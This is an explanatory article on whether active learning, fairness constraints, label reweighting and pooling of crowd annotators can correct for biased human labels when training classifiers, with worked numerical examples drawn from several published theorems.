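# Can feedback from biased people make machine-learning models fairer?

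## Active learning, biased annotators and what "fairer" means

Supervised machine learning fits a model to examples that already have answers, called labels. A loan file might be labeled "repaid", a social media post "offensive", or a job application "invite". The model then predicts labels for new cases. Very often the labels come from annotators, people who read each case and judge it. If annotators are prejudiced against some of the people whose cases they read, their labels will reflect that prejudice, and so will a model that reproduces those labels well.

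In interactive methods, the annotator and the algorithm take turns. The best known is active learning, in which the algorithm chooses which unlabelled examples a person should label next. In some versions, the person gives more than a label, such as a reason for it. Can this kind of exchange produce a fairer model when the annotator is biased?

The question grew out of a remark about future work in *Active Learning++*, where Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) proposed that annotators should explain their labels as well as give them. They wrote that it would be interesting to see whether the approach could help build a fairer model "given a fair oracle". "Oracle" is the field's term for whoever answers the algorithm's queries, and it suggests an infallibility that annotators lack. Ghai's doctoral dissertation, *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023), repeated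 the sentence, still as future work. Ghai evidently did not expect fair oracles to be easy to find, since the same chapter proposes measuring each crowd worker's bias by showing them a statement about women and the same statement about men, then checking whether the two labels match.

When the annotator is fair, the problem is the rather ordinary one of getting enough good labels for every group at an acceptable cost. It is harder when the annotator is unfair.

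### The active learning loop

Labels cost money and time, and a random choice of what to label can waste both. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, give the example of a category to which one text in a thousand belongs. With a budget of 500 labels, a random sample will usually contain no member of the category at all, and a model cannot learn to recognise something it has no examples of. Their remedy was to let the current model steer the choice:

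1. The annotator labels a small starting set, and the algorithm fits a first model to it.
2. The algorithm applies that model to a large pool of unlabelled examples and picks the few it is least certain about.
3. The annotator labels those few.
4. The algorithm adds them to the labelled set, fits a new model to the whole set and goes back to step 2, until the budget or the annotator's patience runs out.

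Picking the least certain examples is called uncertainty sampling, and it remains a standard way to do step 2. For a yes-or-no label, the model gives each example a probability p of being a "yes", and the algorithm queries the examples with p closest to 0.5. Many later systems measure uncertainty by Shannon entropy, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which also peaks at p = 0.5 and so picks the same examples when there are two classes.

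When sorting newswire headlines, Lewis and Gale needed up to 500 times fewer labels to reach a given level of effectiveness. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, illustrates why with a toy case in which a model has to draw the line between two overlapping clouds, with 400 points in total. Labelling thirty randomly chosen points gave an accuracy of 0.7, because most of those points lay far from where the line should go. Accuracy rose to 0.9 when the thirty points were chosen by uncertainty sampling instead.

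The fourth step matters most for fairness. Settles notes that once a query is answered, the learner usually makes no further assumptions and adds the new example to the labelled set. The basic loop has no step for questioning an answer, and the model's uncertainty is about what this annotator would say. Active learning can therefore make it faster to learn a biased standard as well as a fair one. Suppose an annotator holds women to a higher standard than men. The model's uncertain cases among women will tend to cluster around that higher standard, so the algorithm will ask about those cases and learn the double standard from fewer questions than random sampling would need.

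A yes-or-no label carries one bit of information, and a rationale, the annotator's stated reason for the label, can add more. Ghai and colleagues had noticed in an earlier exploratory study that annotators wanted to teach with reasons as well as labels. They chose to ask annotators to rank the input features by importance, and the algorithm uses the ranking when it chooses the next query. Someone judging whether a person earns a high income might put occupation first and education second. These rankings could help with fairness, because "gender" near the top would be a warning that no single label could give. Bias can still go undetected, because the reason comes from the same person as the label, and an annotator who marks women down may sincerely rank education first.

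### Label bias

Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, define the trouble formally. Write Y* for the true label, the one the model ought to learn given its purpose. Write Ỹ for the observed label, the one that an annotator or a record supplies, and G for group membership. The observed label has label bias if for some group g₀

P(Y* = Ỹ | G = g₀) ≠ P(Y* = Ỹ | G ≠ g₀).

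In words, the labels are right more often for one group than for everybody else.

This formula ignores the direction of the errors. Suppose an annotator wrongly rejects 10 of 100 women and wrongly approves 10 of 100 men. The labels are right 90% of the time in both groups, so the formula shows no bias, although every mistake favours the men. *Bias-Aware Mislabeling Detection via Decoupled Confident Learning* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2025) uses a test that detects this bias. Under that test, label bias is present if either of two error rates differs between groups: the chance that a truly positive case gets a negative label, P(Ỹ = 0 | Y* = 1, G = g), or the chance that a truly negative case gets a positive one, P(Ỹ = 1 | Y* = 0, G = g).

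Label noise is a wider term that covers any labelling error, including errors unrelated to group. Lewis and Gale's headlines, for example, were noisy because the category "bonds" was built from keywords in the news agency's files, so it included an obituary of the ornithologist James Bond. A model with enough examples can often average out such errors because they follow no consistent pattern. Bias against one group is consistent, so adding more labels with the same bias only reinforces it in the model. Methods designed for label noise do not necessarily work for label bias. They commonly assume that the chance of an error depends only on the true label, which, as Li and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper, rules out label bias.

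The 2022 paper distinguishes three sources of bias. One is a construct gap, where the record measures something other than the thing of interest. The standard example comes from a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. The algorithm predicted health costs as a stand-in for health needs. Black patients had historically had less access to care, so their costs were lower than those of equally ill white patients, and the algorithm put healthier white patients ahead of sicker Black ones. This could happen even if the cost figures were accurate and nobody had misjudged a patient.

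In label measurement bias, by contrast, the instrument measures the right quantity but is less accurate for some people. Pulse oximeters, the clips that read blood oxygen through the skin, miss dangerously low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. A model that learned to adjust ventilators from those readings would also learn the instrument's error.

The bias at issue here is human labelling bias, in which annotators' judgements systematically disfavour a group. Li and colleagues cite research by Sap and colleagues on widely used collections of tweets, which found that annotators were more likely to mark a tweet as offensive if it appeared to be in African American English. They also cite a study in which people who scored higher on a questionnaire measuring sexism were less likely to notice gender bias in image search results. The second finding is a problem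 for any plan that relies on annotators to correct the bias themselves, since the most biased annotators may be the least able to notice it.

These sources occur together in practice. A company that trains a hiring model on past promotions has both a construct gap, because promotion is not the same as skill, and human labelling bias, because managers decided the promotions.

Li and colleagues write that label bias "cannot be determined on the basis of data alone", because its definition refers to Y*, which depends on what the model is for. The Adult dataset, a widely used extract from the 1994 American census, records whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. About a third of the men and about a tenth of the women did. This column may be an accurate record of income, but it is biased against women when used as a stand-in for how much pay people's skills deserve. Nobody can determine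 from statistics on the column alone which use is intended.

Researchers have nevertheless built tools that flag suspicious labels, and some work well in tests, but they rely on assumptions about the truth. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) relabeled a fifth of the handwritten 9s in a training set as "4", then estimated how much each training example had contributed to the model's later mistakes. At one threshold, the method caught almost 90% of the changed labels and wrongly flagged only 0.4% of the rest. But the researchers had altered only the training labels, so they could use trustworthy test labels to identify the model's mistakes. The 2025 detection method of Li and colleagues doesn't need true labels. It trains a separate model for each group and flags the labels that contradict that model's confident predictions. Its guarantee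 holds only if both error rates in the labels stay below 0.5 in every group and the predictions behave as the theorem requires. If annotators rejected most of the qualified women, for example, the first condition would fail, and the method would tend to flag the correct labels because they would be in the minority.

### Three measures of fairness, on two sets of labels

"Fairer" also needs a definition, and three measures are common. In each, Ŷ is the model's prediction and a "positive" is the outcome people want, such as an approval.

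Demographic parity holds when the rate of positive predictions, P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g), is the same for every group. Equal opportunity holds when the true positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = g), is the same for every group. This is the rate of positive predictions among people whose label is positive. Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and also equal false positive rates, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = g), which are the rates of positive predictions among people whose label is negative.

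The last two definitions use Y without specifying whether it means the observed label or the true one, which causes a good deal of confusion.

A small example shows how much the two can differ. A hundred men and a hundred women apply for something, and 50 in each group are qualified. The annotator approves all 50 qualified men but only 25 of the qualified women, and rejects everyone else. A model learns to copy these labels perfectly.

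| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Truly qualified | 50 | 50 |
| Approved by the annotator, and so by the model | 50 | 25 |
| True positive rate on observed labels | 50/50 = 100% | 25/25 = 100% |
| True positive rate on true labels | 50/50 = 100% | 25/50 = 50% |
| False positive rate, on either set of labels | 0% | 0% |
| Share approved | 50% | 25% |

The model makes no errors on the observed labels, so it has no equal opportunity gap and satisfies equalized odds. On the true labels, however, a qualified man is certain to be approved, while a qualified woman has an even chance. An auditor with only the annotator's labels could not find this gap with either measure, however large the sample. The women's error rate is exactly 0.5, which is just outside the range covered by the guarantee of the detection method above.

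Demographic parity needs no labels, only predictions and group membership, which is an advantage when the labels are suspect. Here it shows a gap of 25 percentage points. But it would show the same gap in a second population where only 25 of the women are qualified and the annotator is fair. The approvals would again be 50 and 25, and closing the gap would mean approving 25 unqualified women or turning away 25 qualified men. Reading a parity gap as unfairness assumes that the base rates, the shares of each group whose true label is positive, are equal. Li and colleagues object that they often differ, since some diseases are more common in some populations and hate speech targets some groups more than others.

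Parity also doesn't guarantee that qualified people benefit. In the first population, a model could reach parity by approving 25 more women, all of them unqualified. Both groups would then have an approval rate of 50%, but the true positive rate for women would still be 50%. The annotator's labels for women don't help identify the qualified women among the 75 rejected, because all 75 have the same label. The men's labels might help if qualified women resemble qualified men in the features available to the model.

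All the harm in the example falls on the women's true positive rate, and experiments with deliberately damaged data show a similar pattern. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) compares removing members of the disadvantaged group from a training set with flipping some of that group's positive labels. Flipping labels harmed fairness considerably more, and it lowered the group's true positive rate on every dataset. This matters for active learning because its obvious way to improve fairness is to request labels for more examples from the neglected group. That helps when the group has too few examples, but if the labels are biased, it adds more biased labels.

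Measuring fairness on biased labels can also make a model look fairer as it becomes less fair, which is worse than hiding a constant unfairness. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) trained models to outline regions in photographs of faces. They shrank the outlines in a growing share of the women's training images, left the men's alone, and scored the models by how well the predicted and labelled regions overlapped. When the share of women's images with shrunken outlines rose from 50% to 75%, the gap between men's and women's scores narrowed from 11.4% to 10.0% on the observed labels but widened from 5.5% to 17.0% on the clean labels. They call this the "biased ruler effect".

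Fairness penalties gave mixed results in the same experiments. When half the women's face outlines were spoiled, a penalty on equalized odds gaps, computed from the observed labels, left the true gap at 5.7 points, compared with 5.5 without the penalty. On photographs of skin lesions, grouped by lighter and darker skin, the same penalty cut the true gap from 19.6 points to 13.9. A constraint computed on biased labels can therefore help, but without clean labels nobody can tell whether it has. Parikh and colleagues also tried an audit that needs no clean labels, comparing the given outlines with the model's own confident predictions. With half the women's images spoiled, the estimated net shortfall in their outlines was 6.1%. With all of them spoiled, the estimate dropped to 2.9%, because the model had learned to predict shrunken outlines.

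Li and colleagues observe that most proposals for fairer active learning use a fairness measure to help choose the next query, but compute that measure from labels the annotator has already supplied. This is a problem when the annotator is biased, because those labels may be biased too.

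## What can be proved about learning from one biased source of labels

A fairness measure computed from biased labels can mislead, but in some circumstances it leads the learner to the right model. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proves a result of this kind that much later work builds on. It considers a decision-maker, such as a lender or an employer, who has labels from a biased annotator and whose only goal is the model that would be most accurate on the true labels. Under the paper's assumptions, training with a fairness constraint produces exactly that model, even if the annotator has rejected most of the qualified people in one group. These assumptions are strong, and active learning violates at least one of them.

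### A model of an unfair annotator

Blum and Stangl split the population into an advantaged Group A and a disadvantaged Group B, which makes up a share r of the whole. Each group has a best classifier, meaning the rule that makes the fewest mistakes about true labels from the features available. The labels then come about in three steps:

1. The best classifier for a person's group would either approve or reject them. It approves the same share p of each group.
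2. The person's true label matches that verdict with probability 1 − η and contradicts it with probability η. This rate is below ½ and equal in both groups, and it covers everything the features cannot predict.
3. If the person belongs to Group B and their true label is positive, the annotator changes it to negative with probability v. The annotator gets every other label right.

If p and η are the same for both groups, the groups have the same base rate, p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η. Their best classifiers may still differ. If one classifier were best for both, a learner could find it from Group A's clean labels and ignore Group B's.

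Take 4,000 applicants, with r = 0.25, p = 0.5, η = 0.1 and v = 0.5. The expected numbers are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Best classifier would approve | 1,500 | 500 |
| Truly positive among those | 1,350 | 450 |
| Labelled positive among those | 1,350 | 225 |
| Best classifier would reject | 1,500 | 500 |
| Truly positive among those | 150 | 50 |
| Labelled positive among those | 150 | 25 |

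Ordinary training looks for the classifier that disagrees with the fewest labels. Of the 500 people in Group B whom the best classifier would approve, 225 have positive labels and 275 have negative ones. Rejecting all 500 therefore produces 50 fewer disagreements than approving them. The learner can't pick out the 225, because the annotator's flips are unrelated to the features. So it rejects everyone in Group B, including the 500 people whose true label is positive.

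This happens whenever (1 − η)(1 − v) falls below ½. With η = 0.1, it does not happen when an annotator flips 44% of Group B's positives, but it does at 45%. The change is this sudden because the simplified set-up assumes that everyone the best classifier approves is equally likely to be truly positive. The experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* found damage before that point, with a sizeable effect on fairness at a flip factor of 0.2, on a scale where 1 is the maximum.

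### Why the equal opportunity constraint still works

Training can require equal true positive rates in the two groups, computed on the annotator's labels. It then recovers the best classifier only if that classifier satisfies this constraint on the biased data and every other classifier that satisfies it has lower measured accuracy on that data.

In the example, the best classifier approves 1,350 of Group A's 1,500 positives, or 90%. In Group B it also approves 90%, whether measured on the 500 true positives (450 approved) or on the 250 still labeled positive after the flips (225 approved). The rate doesn't change because the annotator flipped half the positives at random, so those left are a representative sample of the originals.

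Rejecting all of Group B would give that group a true positive rate of zero. The constraint allows this only if the model also rejects every labelled positive in Group A, and rejecting all of Group A does that with the fewest disagreements. This would remove 50 disagreements in Group B but add 1,200 in Group A, which is larger and has clean labels, so the learner keeps the best classifier.

Blum and Stangl's general proof follows similar lines. They take any classifier that meets the constraint and adjust it, without raising its apparent error, until it is either only too strict or only too lenient, by the same amount in both groups. Apparent error is then a linear function of that amount. Its minimum must lie at one end of the range, which leaves three candidates: the best classifier, rejecting everyone and approving everyone. The theorem's two inequalities make the best classifier win.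 When the data contain flips but no missing people, they are:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2v) − η] > 0, so that it beats rejecting everyone, and

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η) − η(1 − 2v)] > 0, so that it beats approving everyone.

These conditions simplify to 1 − 2η − 2rv(1 − η) > 0 and 1 − 2η + 2rvη > 0. Since η is below ½, the second condition, which rules out a model that approves everyone, always holds. Recovery can therefore fail only by producing a model that rejects everyone. In the example, the two expressions equal 0.575 and 0.825, both positive, so recovery succeeds.

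The equal opportunity constraint fails if the biased group is large, the labels are hard to predict and the annotator is harsh. With r = 0.5, η = 0.3 and v = 0.9, the quantity that must be positive to rule out rejecting everyone is −0.23. Among 4,000 applicants, again with p = 0.5, rejecting all of Group B removes 860 disagreements with the labels, while rejecting all of Group A adds only 400. The constrained learner therefore rejects everyone, which satisfies equal opportunity only because both true positive rates are zero. Unconstrained training would also have rejected all of Group B, but it would have judged Group A correctly, so the constraint harms Group A without helping Group B.

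Wang, Liu and Levy (2020) warn more broadly, in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, that parity constraints on noisy labels can reduce accuracy for the group whose labels are clean. In Blum and Stangl's setting, however, the constraint works for any v below 1 if Group B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below ⅓, or if Group B is at most a third of the population and η is below ¼.

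After the flips, equalized odds rules out the best classifier, because it also requires the two groups to have equal false positive rates. In the first example, 750 people in Group B have negative labels, and the best classifier approves 275 of them, or 37%. In Group A, it approves 150 of the 1,500 people with negative labels, or 10%.

Blum and Stangl also consider demographic parity inadequate, but their counterexample depends on positive examples missing from the data. If half of Group B's positives disappear, with p = ½ and η = 0, the best classifier approves only a third of the group's remaining members, compared with half of Group A. Flipping labels removes nobody from the data. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, prove that it leaves the distribution of features and groups unchanged, so the best classifier still approves equal shares of both groups.

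Sharma and Deshpande's *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2024) gives the exact conditions under which a demographic parity constraint recovers the best classifier. When nobody is missing from the data, these conditions reduce to the same two inequalities as for equal opportunity, so under them demographic parity does work if flipped labels are the only bias. The theorem also allows for missing people, but its proof measures approval rates on the original population, whereas Blum and Stangl measure them on the data that remain after people have been removed.

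### Beyond the original theorem

Sharma and Deshpande's proof also helps explain why a suitable constraint works. For each person in Group B, the flips multiply the chance of a positive label by 1 − v. In the first example, chances of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.45 and 0.05. The order of people within the group stays the same, but they all now fall below the usual cut-off of ½. A suitable constraint in effect lowers Group B's cut-off to between 0.05 and 0.45. The model must therefore be able to treat the groups differently, by using group membership or inferring it from other features.

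This approach strengthens the original theorem by showing that the two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient. It also shows that they remain sufficient when η varies from person to person, provided η never exceeds some bound δ below ½ and the groups still have equal base rates. The formulas then use δ in place of η.

Even bounded noise rules out true borderline cases, people whose chance of being positive is close to 50%. To cover arbitrary data, Sharma and Deshpande consider a classifier that can decline to judge someone at a penalty δ. It declines when the person's chance of being positive lies between δ and 1 − δ. If its predictions satisfy equal opportunity on the people it judges, and the same inequalities hold, a constrained model trained on the biased labels will agree with all those predictions. The theorem guarantees nothing about the people it declines to judge, and uncertainty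 sampling tends to select those people for labeling.

Another theorem covers any family of models, such as all linear ones. It requires the best model in the family to be fair and to remain the best after distortions of size ε in the label probabilities. With flips alone, the condition becomes rv ≤ ε, so the first example would need an ε of at least 0.125. A practitioner would struggle to check this, because the definition refers to the true label probabilities.

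### Reweighting the examples

A learner can give some labels more weight instead of constraining the model. In Blum and Stangl's version, each positive label in Group B counts Z times, with Z chosen so that the weighted share of positives matches Group A's. In the first example, Z is 3. The weighted labels for people in Group B who deserve approval are then 675 positive and 275 negative, and those for the rest of the group are 75 positive and 475 negative, so ordinary training recovers the best classifier.

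Reweighting also works in the example where the equal opportunity constraint failed. In that example, Z is 19, and the corresponding totals are 1,330 to 930 and 570 to 970. But the correction depends on the exact form of the bias. Blum and Stangl describe a case in which an annotator flips half of Group B's positives and two thirds of the group's negatives are missing. The share of positive labels then looks normal, so Z is 1 and reweighting changes nothing, but the equal opportunity constraint would still succeed.

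Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, start from a different picture of the annotator. They assume that the true labels satisfy some fairness constraint, and that the annotator is trying to be accurate but has a bias of a certain size. Among all labellings with that much bias, the observed one is the closest to the truth. They measure closeness by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Solving this minimisation problem gives

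y_bias(y | x) ∝ y_true(y | x) · exp(−Σ λₖcₖ(x, y)).

Here y_true(y | x) is the true probability of label y for someone with features x, and y_bias(y | x) is the probability that the annotator gives it. Each cₖ expresses one fairness constraint, and λₖ is a number that reflects how strongly the annotator violates it. Moving the exponential to the other side gives the true probabilities in terms of the biased ones:

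y_true(y | x) ∝ y_bias(y | x) · exp(Σ λₖcₖ(x, y)).

The learner can weight each example by the exponential factor, scaled so that the weights for the two possible labels add up to 1. Training on the biased labels with these weights is equivalent to training on the true labels over a somewhat different mix of people. Jiang and Nachum see a legal advantage in leaving the labels unchanged, since training on altered labels could count as using falsified data.

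For demographic parity, the formula means the annotator multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same factor for everyone in a group. If the factor is ¼, a 99% chance of a positive label drops to 96%, a 90% chance to 69%, and a 50% chance to 20%. This annotator holds the group to a higher standard, which mostly hurts borderline people. Blum and Stangl's annotator, with v = 0.5, would halve all three chances. The two theorems thus concern different kinds of prejudice, so a guarantee against one kind does not necessarily hold for the other.

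Nobody knows the λ values in advance, so the algorithm searches for them:

1. Give all examples equal weight and train a classifier.
2. Compare each group's rate of positive predictions with the overall rate.
3. If a group's rate is too low, increase the weight of its positive examples and reduce the weight of its negative ones.
4. Retrain, and repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds.

The constraints for equal opportunity and equalized odds depend on the true labels, which are unknown. The algorithm instead uses weights that depend only on group and observed label.

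Jiang and Nachum compared this method with unconstrained training and two established fairness methods on five public datasets, using four fairness measures. The method had the smallest fairness violation in 15 of the 20 comparisons. On the Adult census data, the demographic parity violation fell from 0.117 to 0.004, while the error rate rose from 14.2% to 16.5%. On a dataset about crime in American communities, the error rate rose from 11.6% to 30.1%. Errors were measured against the recorded labels, which are the only labels in the datasets, so the experiment can't show whether the added errors are real mistakes or corrections of biased labels.

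The true labels are known in their test on handwritten digits, so it can show whether reweighting corrects for wrong ones. They picked 20% of the training images at random and relabelled them as "2". Ordinary training then reached 88.2% accuracy on the true test labels, the better of the two established methods reached 94.1%, and reweighting reached 96.2%, close to the 97.9% from clean training data. This is good evidence that reweighting can undo a known distortion, but the test was fairly easy. The algorithm's target was a 10% share of 2s, which is the true share. About four fifths of the images of every other digit also kept their correct label, so the majority was still right, unlike in the first hiring example above.

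### Equal base rates

Both approaches need information about Group B's true labels that its observed labels don't contain. They get it by assuming that the groups are alike in some respect, usually in their base rates. Blum and Stangl build equal base rates into their model and infer v by comparing the share of positive labels in the two groups. Jiang and Nachum assume that the true labels satisfy whichever constraint the user has chosen. With demographic parity, that again means equal base rates. Asking several annotators could also provide the missing information.

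If the assumption is wrong, the method corrects for a prejudice that doesn't exist. In the earlier population, where the annotator is fair and there are half as many qualified women as men, reweighting would estimate v as 0.5 and count every woman's positive label three times.

The equal opportunity constraint can also forbid the best classifier. If η is still 0.1 but the best classifier approves 50% of Group A and 20% of Group B, its true positive rates on the true labels are 90% and 69%, so the constraint would forbid it even with a flawless annotator. The exception is when the features predict the labels perfectly. Both rates are then 100% whatever the base rates, so the best classifier satisfies equal opportunity, though it still violates demographic parity if the base rates differ.

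Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, call a population "ideal" if the most accurate classifier is also exactly fair, however one weighs the two kinds of error. They point out that Blum and Stangl's population is ideal by construction. They then show how demanding this is in the simple case of a single feature, such as a test score, that follows a bell curve within each group and class. For equal opportunity, the population is ideal only if three things match across the groups:

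- the ratio of positives to negatives
- the distance between the average scores of positives and negatives, measured in standard deviations
- the ratio between the spreads of the two curves

Equal base rates are plausible in some settings. Blum and Stangl mention offences for which arrest rates differ greatly between groups although the groups commit them at similar rates. But evidence that the base rates are equal has to come from outside the labels. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) drops the assumption of equal base rates and lets each group's rate change between training and use. True and false positive rates carry over, and unlabelled data are enough to estimate the new base rates. However, the theorem requires correct labels in the original data, so it doesn't apply when the annotator is biased.

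### Flips unrelated to a person's other features

The equal opportunity argument depended on the annotator flipping positives at random within Group B. Suppose instead that the annotator in the first example still flips 225 of the 450 positives whom the best classifier would approve, but none of the 50 it would reject. Group B then has 225 positive labels among the people the classifier approves and 50 among those it rejects. The classifier's observed true positive rate in Group B is 225/275, or 82%, against 90% in Group A, so the constraint rules out the best classifier.

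The earlier example of a hundred men and a hundred women was an extreme case of this. The model copied the annotator's labels perfectly, which is possible only if the features reveal which qualified women the annotator will reject.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) proves a formula that applies here, although it was derived for a setting where outcomes are known only for people who received a positive decision. If the labels are correct for everyone the model approves, the observed true positive rate equals the real one multiplied by κ, the number of people who are actually positive divided by the number labeled positive. For the women, κ is 50/25 = 2, so a real rate of 50% is observed as 100%. The formula doesn't assume that labels are flipped at random, but using it to correct the measurement requires an estimate of the group's true base rate.

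### A known direction of bias

Blum and Stangl's annotator harms only Group B. Their theorem no longer holds if an annotator favours Group A by approving unqualified people, although the resulting gap between the groups looks similar. In the first example, suppose the annotator also labels a fifth of Group A's 1,500 true negatives as positive. Group A now has 1,800 positive labels. The best classifier approves 1,380 of those people, or 77%, compared with 90% in Group B, so the equal opportunity constraint excludes that classifier.

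Favier and colleagues derived a way to check whether equal base rates and random label flips could have produced a given dataset. In one of their toy datasets, all the men with only a bachelor's degree have negative labels and all those with a doctorate have positive ones. Under the model, the men's true base rate must then be 5/7, or 71%, while the women's must be between 27% and 41%. No single base rate fits both groups, so at least one of the assumptions is false.

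Passing the check leaves much uncertain about the annotator's bias. In another of their datasets, 50 of 90 men and 40 of 90 women have positive labels, and any common base rate from ⅓ to ⅔ is possible. If the true rate is 5/9, the annotator may have rejected one in five qualified women. If it is 4/9, the annotator may have judged the women correctly and approved one in five unqualified men. The labels fit both explanations equally well, but the two require opposite corrections.

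### Unlimited, randomly sampled data

Blum and Stangl work in the limit of infinite data. In their model with p = 0.5 and v = 0.9, a hundred labels from Group B would include about five positives, and reweighting would count each of them 19 times. Jiang and Nachum give a rate for finite samples, but they assume that the λ values are already correct. Their bound on the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(4 + 2D)), where n is the number of examples and D the number of features. With ten features, halving the bound takes about 17 million times as many labels. Real performance may be much better than the bound, particularly if the features are closely related, but the theorem guarantees little for someone who can collect only 500 labels.

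Active learning adds a separate problem because the algorithm chooses which examples get labelled. In the first example, with random flips, the algorithm might query people in Group B twice as often if the best classifier would reject them. The positive labels for people that classifier would accept and people it would reject would then be in the ratio 225 to 50 instead of 225 to 25. The observed true positive rate would again be 82%, although the annotator's behaviour hasn't changed. If the algorithm sampled Group A evenly, the constraint would exclude the best classifier.

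The choice of examples can also change how often the labels are wrong. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) notes that uncertainty sampling favors uncertain cases, which typically have noisier labels. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026) therefore tests uncertainty sampling both with a constant error rate and with errors that become more likely as cases get harder. It does not claim that existing theoretical guarantees carry over when errors depend on difficulty.

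*Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) includes a proposition that a fairness constraint can slow the correction of biased estimates when a classifier's own decisions determine which data it gets. This happens because the constrained classifier gets data on a narrower range of people.

None of these theorems covers an active learner with a single biased annotator. A partial remedy is to use some of the labeling budget on randomly chosen people and compute the constraint from their labels alone, but this takes many labels. In the first example, a hundred random labels from Group B would include about 25 positives, which would pin down a true positive rate of 90% only to within roughly 12 percentage points.

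## Pooling annotators and correcting their labels

A team that distrusts one annotator can ask several people to label each case and use the majority label. This removes bias only if annotators are right more than half the time about every group.

Suppose annotators vote on whether a person is qualified and make mistakes independently. Each annotator recognises a qualified man with probability 0.8. The other two columns show lower probabilities that might apply to qualified women.

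| Annotators voting | Majority recognises the person, if each does with probability 0.8 | If each does with probability 0.6 | If each does with probability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 94% | 68% | 32% |
| 15 | 99.6% | 79% | 21% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 98% | 2% |

If annotators recognise qualified women with probability 0.6, pooling the labels of 101 annotators narrows the gap between men and women from 20 percentage points to 2. If the probability is 0.4, pooling the same number widens the gap from 40 points to 98.

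Even at 0.6, the gap widens before it narrows, because the majority's accuracy at first rises faster for men. The gap is 26 points with five annotators and still 21 with fifteen, and real projects often use groups this small.

Asking one person 101 times does not have the same effect. Suppose an annotator rejects qualified women with a gap in their employment history 90% of the time and approves other qualified women 90% of the time. If half of qualified women have such a gap, the annotator approves 50% of all qualified women when asked once. If we take the majority of many repeated answers, we approve every qualified woman without a gap and none with one, which is still 50%. Repetition averages out only the errors that vary from one answer to the next, so a stable prejudice remains. Asking 101 different people who all disliked employment gaps would do no better, because their mistakes would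 not be independent.

Majority voting also wastes information. Suppose annotators miss 60% of qualified women but never approve an unqualified one. A single approval proves that a woman is qualified, and with 101 independent annotators almost every qualified woman would get at least one. Approving every woman who gets an approval would be nearly perfect, while the majority would reject about 98% of qualified women. Suppose instead that annotators also wrongly approve 60% of unqualified women. The best rule is then to reverse the majority's decision. Choosing between these rules requires knowing how the annotators err.

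### What a large crowd converges to

Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, compare majority voting with a Bayesian vote, which takes each annotator's error rates into account. The Bayesian vote starts from the odds that a member of the group is truly positive. For each annotator's answer, it multiplies those odds by

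P(this answer | Y* = 1, group) / P(this answer | Y* = 0, group),

and it labels the person positive if the final odds are at least even.

They measure fairness by the demographic parity gap. Their main theorem gives conditions under which the gap in the pooled labels converges to the gap in the true labels as the crowd grows, so the limit is zero only if the base rates are equal.

For majority voting, let g be the share of annotators whose accuracy is at least ½ + ε on every kind of case in both groups. Let h be the share who do worse than chance but still have an accuracy of at least C. In a large crowd, convergence requires

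g(1 + 2ε) + 2Ch > 1.

Halving both sides gives g(½ + ε) + hC > ½. Average accuracy must exceed one half even if all annotators are as inaccurate as their category allows and those in neither category are always wrong. If C is zero, more than 62.5% of the crowd must have an accuracy of at least 0.8, or more than 83% must have an accuracy of at least 0.6. An annotator who labels 80% of men and 40% of women correctly does not count towards either share.

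The Bayesian vote has a weaker requirement. If pᵣ is the accuracy of annotator r, the sum of (pᵣ − ½)² must grow without limit as annotators join. An annotator with an accuracy of 0.4 contributes as much as one with 0.6, because the vote can reverse the answers of an annotator who is wrong more often than right.

But this works only if the accuracies are known, and Singer and colleagues estimated them by comparing annotators' answers with true labels. They also tested the Dawid–Skene method, a 1979 procedure that doesn't need true labels. It infers labels from the votes, estimates each annotator's accuracy against those labels, and repeats. Their version starts by assuming that everyone is right 70% of the time about both groups. If errors are equally likely in both directions, a crowd that is usually wrong about women produces the same votes as a crowd that is usually right about a population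 with the opposite labels, and only the starting assumption favours one explanation over the other.

Labels can be wrong even when their parity gap is the right size. In one simulation, the annotators' accuracies lay between 0.49 and 0.51, so their answers were close to random. The gap in the majority's labels still converged to the true gap, because random answers favour neither group. Reversing every label in a dataset would also leave the size of the gap unchanged.

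### Small crowds and aligned biases

For small crowds, Singer and colleagues derive an upper bound on the majority's parity gap:

gap of the majority ≤ (0.47 / √V) × (sum of the annotators' own gaps).

V is the smaller of two totals, one for each group. Each total is the sum of l(1 − l) over all annotators, where l is an annotator's approval rate in that group. If all annotators have similar gaps in the same direction, the sum of gaps grows in proportion to the number of annotators, R, but √V grows only with √R. The bound therefore grows with √R until it reaches 1.

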